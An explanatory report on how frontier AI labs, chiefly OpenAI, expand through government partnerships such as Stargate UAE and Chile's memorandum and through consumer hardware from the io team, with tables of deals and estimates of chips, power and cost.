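# How frontier AI labs expand through sovereign partnerships and consumer hardware

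## What are sovereign partnerships and lab-made devices?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current ability. Most people use these models through an app, or through software that another business runs on a cloud service. Since early 2025, several labs have been working on two more ways to reach people. One is the sovereign partnership, an agreement between a lab and a national government or state-controlled company to supply AI models, training, computing capacity or a mix of these. The other is consumer hardware that a lab designs or pays for, such as a speaker that answers questions.

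OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is pursuing both. On 7 May 2025 it launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme of agreements with governments (OpenAI, 2025). Two weeks later it announced that it would absorb io, a hardware firm founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive. These are mostly separate businesses, with different buyers and different laws. This report covers them together because both respond to somebody else controlling a lab's access to its users, a problem that is much worse for some labs than for others.

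### Labs with and without devices of their own

OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco, Mistral in Paris and Cohere in Toronto are independent labs, meaning that no maker of phones or operating systems controls them, though Microsoft holds a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Mistral and Cohere have not matched the best American models, but a government that wants a Western supplier from outside the United States has few other options.

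Google and Meta also train large models, and both already sell devices. Google owns the Android operating system, runs its app store and makes Pixel phones, so it can put a new model on many phones without another company's permission. Meta has less control because, although it sells smart glasses and headsets, most people open its apps on phones that run Apple's or Google's software.

An independent lab needs permission from *gatekeepers*, the companies that control the phones, operating systems or app stores through which others reach users. Apple, for example, sets the terms on which ChatGPT is available on the iPhone. Cloud companies play a similar role. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists the outlets for one of the company's models as Anthropic's own website and tools, followed by the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Google is therefore both Anthropic's distributor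 and its competitor.

Relations between a lab and a gatekeeper can turn hostile once the lab starts making hardware. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, accusing it of stealing trade secrets. MacDailyNews' *OpenAI countersues Apple, alleging trade secret theft and supplier pressure* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed counterclaims on 27 November, accusing Apple of trade-secret theft and of pressuring suppliers.

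### The layers of an AI service

Suppose a pupil in Tallinn types a question into ChatGPT on a school laptop. The laptop sends the text to the application, which adds instructions and forwards everything to a data centre. Chips there hold a copy of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. The chips draw power as they use the weights to compute an answer one fragment at a time, and the answer then travels back to the laptop.

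Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, described these parts as a "five-layer cake" at the 2026 Davos meeting, according to NVIDIA's *‘Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History’*. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists the five layers as energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. The user's device adds a sixth layer.

| Layer | What it consists of | Does a country deal touch it? | Does a consumer device touch it? |
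|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Electricity and a grid connection | Yes, if the deal includes a data centre | Only by adding to demand |
| Data centre | Buildings, cooling, networks | Yes, in the larger deals | Only by adding to demand |
| Chips | The processors that run the model | Yes, usually with US permission | Only by adding to demand, apart from small chips in the product |
| Model weights | The numbers that make up the trained model | Through access; the lab normally keeps control of the weights | Through access, usually over the internet |
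| Application | ChatGPT, Claude and the like | Yes, often in a local version | Yes, as the built-in assistant |
| Device | Laptop, phone, speaker, glasses | Rarely; people use what they have | Yes |

Country deals vary in how far down this table they go. Estonia's stays near the top, with its education ministry putting ChatGPT Edu, a version for schools and universities, into classrooms nationwide. OpenAI says more than 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers use it. The United Arab Emirates' deal reaches the bottom of the table. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a 1-gigawatt cluster of computers in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The partners are the Emirati AI company G42, the American firms Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco, and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

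The lower layers are only useful together, since a permit to import chips does little for a country without the power to run them. Mistral is building a data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, outside Paris, that will have 13,800 Nvidia chips and 44 megawatts of capacity, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). That is about 3 kilowatts per chip. In November 2026 the US government agreed to let up to 300,000 advanced chips go to Qatar. If those chips need about as much power as Mistral's, Qatar would need close to a gigawatt to run them all. This estimate is rough, since the chips may be of other types.

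A consumer device works at the other end. OpenAI's first product from the io team is a speaker with a camera, a battery and no screen, according to Bloomberg reporting that Constantin (2026) summarised in *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*. It still needs power, chips and model weights somewhere, but its owner deals only with the device and its assistant. The two moves overlap at the application, because a lab can offer the same assistant to a ministry and to a household, and improvements for one can carry over to the other.

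### What "sovereign" means, and other terms

*Sovereign AI* is a country's ability to run AI under its own control, but people disagree about how much control this requires. *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), separates "harder" definitions, which require every component to be domestic, from "softer" ones, under which a government keeps some control and regulatory leverage over the foreign technology it depends on. Stanford HAI considers the hard version out of reach for most countries. It also warns that the soft version can create a false sense of security, because the vendors keep the strategic leverage.

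Sovereignty is even harder to judge within a single layer. A data centre might count as sovereign because of where it is, who owns it, or who made its chips, and Stanford HAI finds all three definitions in use. Mistral's site is in France and belongs to a French company, but its chips are American. Stargate UAE is in Abu Dhabi and has an Emirati partner, but its chip supplier and most of its other partners are American.

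Several writers have responded by treating sovereignty as a matter of degree. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) adopts Singh and Sengupta's scheme of four pillars (data, compute, models and norms). On each pillar, a country can fall anywhere between full domestic control and managed interdependence with foreign providers. CSET uses the phrase "partial sovereignty" and gives India as an example. India has its own language models and a public computing programme but relies on American companies for its advanced chips and much of its cloud. France relies more on domestic suppliers but still buys foreign chips. Singapore mixes American and Chinese technology and tries to keep control of governance, data and applications.

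AI labs use a looser definition of sovereign AI. OpenAI argues that few countries can build a frontier model and that governments ask for "sovereign AI they can build with us". Under this definition, a country can have sovereign AI even if an American company owns the model, which the stricter definition rules out. The looser definition suits companies with models to sell, and not only American ones. CSET describes the Chinese developer Zhipu AI marketing "sovereign LLM infrastructure" abroad, meaning Chinese models on hardware inside the buyer's country. To judge a claim that a deal delivers sovereign AI, one therefore needs to know which layers the deal covers and who could switch them off.

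*Compute* is the chips, power and data centres needed to train and run AI models. People in the industry often measure it by the electricity it can draw, as with the 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. CSET estimates that the United States has 75% of the world's AI compute and China has 15%. All other countries share the remaining 10%, which partly explains why governments are receptive when a lab offers to help build more.

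A *memorandum of understanding* (MoU) is a signed statement of intent that usually has no legal force and often commits no money. Chile signed one with OpenAI in November 2026. According to OpenAI, the agreement aims to promote responsible use of AI in public administration, improve civil servants' skills and help local start-ups. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the MoU is non-binding and specifies no investment, and that the details will come later.

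An *export licence* is government permission to send a controlled product or technology to a foreign country or person. The US controls exports of the most advanced AI chips, so a data centre in the Gulf needs US approval to obtain them. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the department will authorise chip exports to Qatar through 2028. ("SI" is the department's abbreviation for "Super Intelligence".) Up to 100,000 chips can go to QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 to data centres that US companies operate in the country. The conditions cover physical access, remote access and checks on who the customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the department that writes and enforces export controls, will monitor compliance.

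### Chronology, 2025 to 2026

- **January 2025:** OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a venture that aims to put up to $500 billion into American AI infrastructure by 2029, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a program to partner with governments on global AI infrastructure*.
- **February 2025:** Several governments at the AI Action Summit in Paris expressed interest in Stargates of their own, as OpenAI's policy chief Chris Lehane later told it.
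- **7 May 2025:** OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, with ten projects as its first goal.
- **21 May 2025:** OpenAI announced the purchase of io, at a price that Kopytoff, Kahn and Oreskovic (2025), in *OpenAI’s hiring of legendary former Apple design boss Jony Ive*, put at $6.5 billion.
- **May 2025:** OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, the first agreement under the new programme.
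- **9 July 2025:** The io team joined OpenAI while Ive and his design firm LoveFrom stayed independent, according to an update to Altman and Ive's *A letter from Sam & Jony* (2025).
- **July 2025:** President Trump ordered a programme to promote "full-stack" exports, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* defines as packages of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications.
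- **January 2026:** OpenAI (2026) extended its country programme to education, health, skills, disaster response, cybersecurity and start-ups.
- **February 2026:** The Information reported that OpenAI was developing a speaker and a lamp and considering glasses, according to MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026).
- **12 June 2026:** Anthropic suspended two models for all customers to comply with a US export-control order, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).
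- **30 June 2026:** Washington lifted those controls.
- **15 July 2026:** OpenAI launched its first hardware product, a $230 keyboard for programmers, less than a week after Apple sued, as The News International reported in *OpenAI unveils first hardware device amid Apple trade secret lawsuit* (2026).
- **17 November 2026:** OpenAI announced its MoU with Chile, with support from the American SI Exports Program, the current name of the scheme that Trump's order created.
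- **23 November 2026:** The Commerce Department announced the Qatar chip deal.
- **27 November 2026:** OpenAI filed its counterclaims against Apple.

### What the two moves have in common

Someone who uses a chatbot app can install a competitor's in a minute. Sovereign partnerships and lab-made devices both make switching slower. In Estonia, a rival with a slightly better model would have to persuade a ministry to retrain thousands of teachers and adapt a new tool to its schools. A data centre that a lab helped to plan ties the lab and the country together for even longer. With a device, the lab chooses which assistant answers and can reach the owner without going through an app store.

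This argument is about incentives, and there is little evidence for it so far. Chile's non-binding MoU does not stop the government from signing with another lab. The speaker has no sales history because OpenAI did not plan to release it until 2027, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *OpenAI hardware timeline unchanged after Apple lawsuit* (Mendes, 2026). A government may still interrupt a route that is safe from competitors, as Anthropic's customers found in June.

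Sovereign partnerships and devices have different buyers and regulators. A ministry or state company can bring in tens of thousands of users with one contract, but it negotiates for months and has to consider voters. A device sells to one household at a time, and TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026) suggests each household would pay $300 or more. A deal that involves advanced chips has to satisfy the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and the host government, while privacy, product-safety and competition regulators oversee a home speaker with a camera.

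Capital is harder to generalise about. The Chilean deal commits no money, while OpenAI agreed to pay $6.5 billion for io before the firm had a product on sale. Country deals become expensive when they involve data centres. SiliconANGLE reports that Mistral borrowed $830 million for its 44 megawatts. At that rate a gigawatt would take about $19 billion, and the loan may not cover everything Mistral has to buy. However, a lab can share that cost with the state, whereas people who buy its devices won't help fund its data centres. OpenAI asks partner countries to help fund their own projects and to invest in the wider Stargate network, and the UAE agreed to put money into Stargate sites in the United States.

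## What do governments and labs agree to when they sign?

Most of these agreements start as a short memorandum that leaves prices, data rules and deadlines to later contracts, which the parties may never write. This is often hard to tell from the announcements. OpenAI signed with Abu Dhabi and with Chile two weeks apart in November 2026, and officials in both places spoke of remaking government with AI. But software was already checking applications to import food in Abu Dhabi, while OpenAI and Chile had agreed to meet every month and work out a plan.

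### The offer in OpenAI for Countries

Chile joined OpenAI for Countries, which was mainly about data centres when it began. At the launch in May 2025, OpenAI offered to help partner countries build data centres on their own soil, arguing that this would support the sovereignty of their data. It also offered their citizens a version of ChatGPT in the local language, for uses such as health care, education and public services. It promised to keep improving the security of its models, including the physical security of the buildings that house them. Local investors and OpenAI would finance a start-up fund in each country. In return, OpenAI wanted partners to invest in Stargate, and said this would support "continued US-led AI leadership". According to McKay in *OpenAI Launches Global Initiative to Spread 'Democratic AI' Infrastructure*, the terms would vary because some countries already had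 data centres to adapt and others would start from nothing.

By one count, OpenAI has passed its first goal of ten projects. Chile's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, says ten other countries have signed, including South Korea, Britain, Italy, Ireland, Australia and Germany. But a signature can mean much less than the projects OpenAI described in 2025. Chile's memorandum commits nobody to a data centre, a start-up fund or an investment in Stargate. It keeps only the original offer's help with using OpenAI's products in government, plus some advice for start-ups. That is far easier for a government to accept and cheaper for OpenAI to provide, which probably helps explain why more than ten countries have signed.

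### What each side hands over

The British, Chilean, Singaporean and Emirati deals all cover AI tools for the public sector, often with training for users. In Chile the first stage is free, but public bodies will have to pay for specific projects, according to El Mostrador's *Ministra Lincolao acuerda con OpenAI capacitar funcionarios* (2026). The binding document in a deal like this is the purchase contract that may follow the memorandum. Data starts to move when staff use a tool on real files. For example, a clerk who asks a chatbot to summarise a benefit claim sends the claimant's details to whoever runs the model. A ministry can end the arrangement by not renewing the contract, though this gets harder once staff rely on the tool in their routine work.

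Some governments go further and arrange access for students or for everybody. Estonia did this for its schools. Malta agreed in May 2026 to give its citizens free ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of the chatbot, as Constantin reports. Either the treasury or OpenAI still has to cover the cost. At the usual $20 a month, subscriptions for all of Malta's roughly 550,000 people would come to about $130 million a year, though a bulk deal would surely cost less and many people won't sign up. The data involved is whatever people type, which in a school includes children's work and perhaps their worries. When the subsidy ends, users have to pay, go back to the free version or switch to something else.

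In safety cooperation, the lab is the one with sensitive information to share. The fourth section of the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (21 July 2025) covers joint work on what OpenAI's models can do and what security risks they bring. This work "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models. It may also include joint research on safety and safeguards.

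The UK government's agreement with OpenAI is "voluntary, not legally binding" and leaves future procurement decisions open. OpenAI could therefore stop sharing at any time, and Britain could still buy from a competitor. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* calls the tasks in the agreement "positive-sounding, but ultimately vague". That seems fair, although the safety section extends an existing partnership with the institute.

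Help for start-ups can be very cheap or very expensive. In Chile, it could be technical advice and mentoring. In Singapore, OpenAI has committed more than S$300 million (about US$234 million) to the AI sector, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore*. The two sides signed a memorandum on 20 May 2026. The Online Citizen's *OpenAI commits over S$300 million to Singapore* (2026) adds that the partnership includes OpenAI's first applied AI lab outside the United States, more than 200 technical jobs, and programmes for training and for small businesses.

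Singapore's agreement is unusual because the lab provides the money. The ministry's permanent secretary, Chng Kai Fong, described one aim as "anchoring global frontier companies here", in a statement that OpenAI published. The S$300 million is not a grant to the state, and much of it presumably pays OpenAI's own engineers, who will adapt its models for banks, hospitals and government agencies that may become customers. It is unclear whether Singapore could enforce the commitment, since it rests on a memorandum.

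### Local versions of a model

The simplest way for a lab to adapt a chatbot to a country is to add standing instructions to every conversation, such as a request to answer in Estonian and follow the national curriculum. The lab can also connect the model to local documents. A deeper method is fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights by training it further on chosen examples. Outsiders can read the instructions if the lab publishes them, but they would have to test a fine-tuned model at length to learn how its answers had changed.

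In the best-known case, OpenAI was working with the Emirati company G42 on a version of ChatGPT that would fit the UAE's language, political outlook and speech restrictions, according to *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026). OpenAI officials told Albergotti that this fine-tuned version was for the UAE government. That limits the harm, since a civil servant drafting letters has less need of an uncensored chatbot than a citizen looking for news. But a lab that has adapted a model to one government's speech rules will find it harder to refuse other governments that ask, including any that want such a model for their whole population.

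OpenAI published an explanation of its approach to security on 17 May 2025, principles for the whole country programme on 12 September 2025, and principles for localising ChatGPT on 6 February 2026, the same day as Albergotti's report. These are the company's own rules, so neither a partner country nor its citizens can enforce them unless a contract includes them.

The 2025 launch announcement had already set a standard for judging local versions. OpenAI presented the programme as a way to spread "democratic AI", which included people's freedom to choose how they direct AI and "the prevention of government use of AI to amass control". The programme's first partner was the UAE, a federation of monarchies. McKay points out that OpenAI had elsewhere counted the whole world as democratically aligned except China and a few of its allies. Almost any government qualifies under a definition that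 broad, so the standard has to apply to what the government does with the model. Tuning a chatbot to speech restrictions is hard to reconcile with that standard.

### Chile's memorandum, clause by clause

Lincolao and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed Chile's three-page memorandum in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, a day before OpenAI announced it. The newspaper El Mercurio saw the text and described it in an article available from Grupo de Diarios América, *Así es el acuerdo entre OpenAI y el MinCiencia que firmó Lincolao* (2026).

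The stated purpose of OpenAI's agreement with Chile is to support the country's ambition to rethink how its government works. Besides training civil servants and helping start-ups, the parties want to improve public services and explore ways to support the science ministry's own technology. The ministry could use AI in its administrative procedures, with OpenAI helping to put new models into use, according to El Español's *OpenAI y Chile firman un acuerdo* (2026).

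Only the science ministry signed, but the text mentions opportunities in health, education, research and economic development, much of which other ministries handle. Lincolao says the foreign ministry reviewed and authorised the document.

The parties will explore the use of ChatGPT Work, ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's programming tool Codex, its advanced models, and products for cybersecurity and health. The word "explore" means that Chile has not ordered any of these products.

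The memorandum contains no commitment to invest, no minimum purchase and no promise of infrastructure in Chile. Any purchase needs a separate agreement, and Lincolao has said that Chile would make such purchases by tender, according to CNN Chile's *Chile quiere jugar en las grandes ligas de la innovación global* (2026).

*Meetings.* OpenAI will join monthly working groups with the ministry, and a joint team will set goals and a first work plan. El Mercurio calls the deal a gateway to the Chilean state, and this looks like its most valuable clause for OpenAI. Even in an open tender, a company that has spent months discussing the ministry's needs with its officials would have a head start on other bidders.

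*Data.* The memorandum doesn't authorise OpenAI to use state databases, according to Cooperativa's *Datos estatales* (2026). It leaves the rules on data processing and information security to future contracts. Lincolao maintains that the agreement involves no data sharing. The researcher Claudia López told Cooperativa she worries that those future contracts could concentrate citizens' information with one supplier. Both can be right, because her concern is about contracts that haven't been written yet.

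The agreement also has confidentiality provisions, according to El Mostrador's *Acuerdo del Gobierno con OpenAI bajo la lupa* (2026). They are odd in a document with so little in it, and opposition politicians have criticized them. Jaime Araya, a member of Congress, argues that transparency should come first when a public body makes an agreement with a multinational company without a procurement process.

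Press accounts of the memorandum's text mention no end date or notice period. Neither side needs one, because the memorandum is non-binding and either can stop attending the meetings.

Araya also asked Chile's Comptroller General, who checks whether public bodies act legally, to establish whether Lincolao had the power to sign. 24 Horas' *Contraloría oficia a Lincolao por acuerdo con OpenAI y pide antecedentes* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's office opened a review and gave the ministry ten working days to supply details. So a non-binding memorandum can still have legal consequences for the official who signs it.

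Chilean specialists disagree about the deal. The computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates asked whether Chile wants to depend on a company that he thinks has so little ethics. Patricio Cofré, who leads the data and AI practice at the consultancy EY in Chile, welcomed the focus on training officials and simplifying procedures, but wants clear rules on data and measurable results. The memorandum includes neither, so it is fair to judge any later contracts by Cofré's conditions.

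### Abu Dhabi's four agreements

Abu Dhabi was much further along when it signed on 2 November 2026. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), which carries the state news agency's text, describes the four agreements:

- The Abu Dhabi government and OpenAI launched a "Machine-Readable Government" initiative, in which AI helps officials to check applications against regulations.
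- The state oil company ADNOC will use OpenAI's models across its operations, with G42 as a partner through its subsidiary Inception42.
- The sovereign investor Mubadala will use AI with OpenAI and Inception42 to analyse investments, find opportunities and assess risks.
- Inception42 and OpenAI will spend five years promoting the use of advanced AI in government, business and education across the UAE.

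Inception42 is a party to three of the four agreements. It will supply consultancy and its own AI skills alongside OpenAI's models, so a local company stands to earn part of the revenue and gain experience. Abu Dhabi hasn't tied itself to one supplier. Inception42 is also building agents that work with Microsoft's Copilot, which is already on the computers of 35,000 Abu Dhabi government employees, according to Semafor's *Microsoft deepens AI ties with UAE to automate government work* (2026).

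The government agreement is the closest to ordinary public services, and it starts with food imports. A hypothetical regulation might require every shipment of frozen chicken to carry a health certificate from the exporting country. The project first turns the regulation into a form that an AI system can apply, spelling out the condition and the required document. When an importer applies, the system compares the papers with each relevant rule and gives the official an assessment that links to the rule. If the system reports a missing certificate, the official can look up the requirement and check the file. The official then makes the decision and remains accountable for it.

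This design is sensible because an official can check a specific claim about a specific rule much faster than a general verdict on an application. It works less well when the system misses a problem, because a clean assessment gives a busy official no reason to look further. How much protection the human decision offers therefore depends on how often officials open the file and disagree with the system, and the announcement gives no figures on this.

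The pilot runs at the emirate's agriculture and food safety authority, and the Department of Government Enablement leads the project. The model runs in data centres inside the UAE, so an application stays in the country while the model processes it, which many governments ask for. Local processing doesn't determine who may see the records afterwards, and OpenAI still controls the model.

Abu Dhabi says it wants to become the world's first "AI-native" government, but according to Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026), "What exists today is a single pilot." The announcements don't indicate how many services will follow. The emirate is spending $3.5 billion on the whole programme, according to Rashid's *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services* (2026), but OpenAI's share isn't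 public.

### How other labs' agreements compare

OpenAI has the largest country programme, but other labs sign similar documents. Anthropic signed a memorandum with the British government in February 2025, five months before OpenAI did. Google DeepMind reached an agreement with Britain that December, which strongly emphasised scientific research. Canada signed a memorandum with Cohere, a Canadian lab, in August 2025 about using AI in government.

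Mistral's deal with the French armed forces ministry is a framework agreement, which sets the terms on which public bodies can order products. Mistral's models run on French infrastructure under the deal, and a defence ministry has obvious reasons to want that from a domestic supplier. Britain has taken the opposite approach and signed non-exclusive agreements with several competing labs, so it can learn from all of them and put off choosing a supplier.

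Smaller AI companies do this too. In the same month as the OpenAI deal, Lincolao made an agreement with the voice-AI firm ElevenLabs that she says will give 185 Chilean start-ups access to the firm's technology.

### The deals and their results

Some of OpenAI's country agreements are about data centres, and these can be as tentative as those about software. OpenAI's *Samsung and SK join Stargate* mentions a memorandum with South Korea's science ministry to evaluate possible sites. In Argentina, OpenAI signed a letter of intent for a Patagonia project projected to cost $25 billion. According to New Energy Events' *OpenAI signs letter of intent for data center in Patagonia*, OpenAI would put in no money at the start and would buy computing capacity only once the site exists.

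The table lists OpenAI's main deals. A dash means that the announcement or news report gives no information on that point.

| Date | Partner and subject | Binding? | Money | Known result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Estonia: ChatGPT Edu in schools | – | – | More than 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers use it | OpenAI |
| May 2025 | UAE: Stargate data centre | – | UAE also invests in US Stargate sites | First 200 megawatts due in 2026 | OpenAI |
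| July 2025 | Britain: public services, safety, infrastructure | No | – | – | UK government |
| October 2025 | South Korea: possible data centres | Memorandum | – | – | OpenAI |
| October 2025 | Argentina: data centre in Patagonia | Letter of intent | $25 billion projected; none from OpenAI upfront | – | New Energy Events |
| May 2026 | Malta: free ChatGPT Plus for citizens | – | – | – | Constantin |
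| May 2026 | Singapore: applied AI lab, training, small businesses | Memorandum | More than S$300 million from OpenAI | More than 200 jobs planned | The Online Citizen |
| November 2026 | Abu Dhabi government: checks on applications | – | – | One pilot in use, on food imports | Gulf News |
| November 2026 | ADNOC and Mubadala: energy and investment analysis | – | – | – | Gulf News |
| November 2026 | Inception42: AI adoption across the UAE | Five-year agreement | – | – | Gulf News |
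| November 2026 | Chile: public sector and start-ups | No | None committed | Work plan still to come | Constantin |

The results column contains little, and most of that is plans. Estonia's figures are the best available, but they come from OpenAI and count users. They don't measure how often a pupil opens ChatGPT, or whether pupils who use it learn more than they otherwise would. To measure the effect on learning, Estonia would need to compare similar classes with and without ChatGPT, using tests that pupils take without its help.

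The main claim about OpenAI's deal with Abu Dhabi is that it will cut government processing times from days to minutes, according to Essaid (2026) in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*. This is still a forecast, but a senior official told Essaid that the partnership began early in 2026, so the authorities may already have data from the pilot. Food imports would be a good place to test the claim, because the authority could compare waiting times before and after the change. Waiting times alone would be a poor measure, since the easiest way to speed up import checks is to miss problems, so the authority could also have experienced inspectors recheck a random sample of applications without seeing the AI's assessment.

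Fast Company Middle East quotes an interviewee named Lootah, who says that AI in public services saves users and businesses 54 million hours a year. If that covers the whole UAE, with about 11 million residents, it is about five hours per person, which is plausible for a country that has moved many renewals and payments online. But the figure is quoted without a method, and much of the saving could come from ordinary online forms rather than AI. It also has no stated connection to the OpenAI agreements. Microsoft's figure of 35,000 computers is firmer, although officials may not use the program on their computers.

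## How do the overseas data-centre projects work, and what has been built?

During 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate data centres in the UAE, Norway and Britain. As far as public reports show, none of the three was running its models by early December 2026. The UAE site, in Abu Dhabi, is the closest to doing so, with two finished buildings that engineers are testing. OpenAI paused the British project in April 2026, and that month Microsoft rented the Norwegian capacity that OpenAI had wanted. A lab can pause or withdraw because it usually commits very little at the start. Other companies find the site, borrow the money and buy the chips, and the lab is a future tenant that may not have signed a lease.

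### Who builds, who pays and who rents

A developer starts with land and a large electricity connection, then needs a building with cooling, tens of thousands of chips, staff and funding. Few developers can cover the cost themselves, so they look for a customer early. The industry term for a customer's commitment or option to use a stated amount of capacity is *offtake*. A developer can show a bank a firm commitment as evidence of future income, borrow money to build, and repay the loan from the customer's rent. An option, or a promise to "explore" offtake, gives the bank much less to lend against.

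The Narvik project, in the Norwegian Arctic, is a good example because most of its participants are known. The developer is Nscale, a London company that builds data centres and rents out the chips inside them. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* describes a plan for Nscale and Aker, a Norwegian industrial group, to each own half of the site. In March 2026, the two companies merged the joint venture into Nscale and Aker became Nscale's largest shareholder, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* (2026). Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV* reports that Nscale has also formed a company with Nordkraft, a regional energy group, to manage the facilities.

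Four commercial banks (ABN AMRO, DNB, Nordea and SEB) and Eksfin, Norway's state export-finance agency, committed $790 million in loans to the Norwegian project in May 2026, according to Nscale (2026). The deal also allows for a second $790 million, not yet committed, to add 115 megawatts. That is about $7 million per megawatt, whereas Stargate UAE is expected to cost about $30 million per megawatt. The Norwegian loans therefore probably pay for buildings and power equipment, with most of the chips financed separately.

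Nvidia supplies the chips at Narvik and part-owns the developer, Nscale, which spends heavily on Nvidia's products. Nscale has applied to list on the New York Stock Exchange, and Nvidia will hold all of its non-voting shares after the listing (Rijo, 2026, *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*).

OpenAI planned to contribute to the Narvik project by renting capacity. It wrote that it "welcomes the opportunity to be an initial offtaker", which didn't oblige it to take any.

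### Stargate UAE

OpenAI has a larger role in Abu Dhabi. G42 builds the 1-gigawatt cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it, according to SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025). Nvidia supplies its GB300 systems, and Cisco provides security and networking. SoftBank's part is less clear, but it may be providing money rather than equipment, since it co-owns the American Stargate venture with OpenAI and Oracle.

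Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). With that backing, G42 depends less on a lab's signature than Nscale does.

The cluster is the first phase of a 5-gigawatt campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the campus the largest of its kind outside the United States. Reuters puts the cost of the first gigawatt at $30 billion. At the same cost per megawatt, the first 200 megawatts would cost about $6 billion.

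Under the deal, the UAE also agreed to invest in Stargate's sites in the United States and to cut its AI ties with China, in return for Nvidia's chips and other advanced technology, which need American licences. OpenAI described the spending in the two countries as "dual investments" but gave no figure for the American part. Its announcement mentioned an Emirati pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, but that is a much broader promise made earlier in 2025. It is therefore hard to tell whether the UAE is investing as much in American data centres as the ones in Abu Dhabi will cost.

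Khazna, G42's data-centre company, has finished the two buildings that will hold the first 200 megawatts, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The site is now entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and computers before customers use them. MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026) confirmed this on 9 December. (The 300 megawatts in that headline include a separate 100-megawatt site in Ajman.) The buildings were therefore ready in time for OpenAI's 2026 target, but with three weeks of the year left, the computing capacity was not yet in service.

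Abu Dhabi's pilot on food imports already runs its AI model in data centres inside the country, so the Emirati government hasn't had to wait for Stargate to use AI. Stargate would mainly add computing capacity, and might also serve users abroad. OpenAI says the site could provide computing within a 2,000-mile radius, reaching up to half the world's population. But that figure includes everyone within range, and a single gigawatt might meet only a small part of their demand.

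The campus's other 4 gigawatts are much less certain. Iran's war with the United States and Israel began in February 2026, and in March Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

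The UAE has been revising its plans since then, according to six people who spoke to Reuters. It will probably build a network of sites across the country instead of a single campus of 26 square kilometres. Officials are considering putting some sites underground and housing the most sensitive data inside mountains. The redesign also includes drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned, and the finished buildings support this for the first phase. Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect the cost or timing of the later phases.

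Spreading the campus out would make it harder to destroy, but might make it less useful for training. Companies usually train a large model on many chips that exchange data constantly, which is easier when the chips are close together. Answering users' questions doesn't require this constant exchange, so a scattered network could still do most of what OpenAI has promised the UAE.

Power is a further constraint. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the whole campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. On that basis, the first gigawatt would add about 5%. A rich country with plenty of gas and sun can manage that, but the full campus would need a lot of new generating capacity.

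### How many chips can 200 megawatts run?

Loughton in Essex is the best site on which to base an estimate, because Nscale planned to install GB300 chips there, the same type that Nvidia is supplying to Abu Dhabi. Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding* gives the two figures needed for the estimate, 50 megawatts and 23,000 chips.

- 50,000 kilowatts ÷ 23,000 chips = about 2.17 kilowatts per chip
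- 200,000 kilowatts ÷ 2.17 kilowatts = about 92,000 chips

The 2.17 kilowatts should include each chip's share of the cooling and other equipment. OpenAI's original plan for Narvik, with 100,000 chips in 230 megawatts, gives a similar 2.3 kilowatts per chip, or 87,000 chips in Abu Dhabi's 200-megawatt first phase. Mistral's French site uses more power per chip, and at that rate the first phase would run only about 63,000. The Loughton figure is probably the closest because the chips are the same.

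Britain's Stargate was far smaller. OpenAI spoke of up to 8,000 chips at first, needing about 17 megawatts, and perhaps 31,000 later, needing about 67 megawatts. Abu Dhabi's first phase could therefore run more than eleven times as many chips as Britain's initial number and about three times as many as the possible later number.

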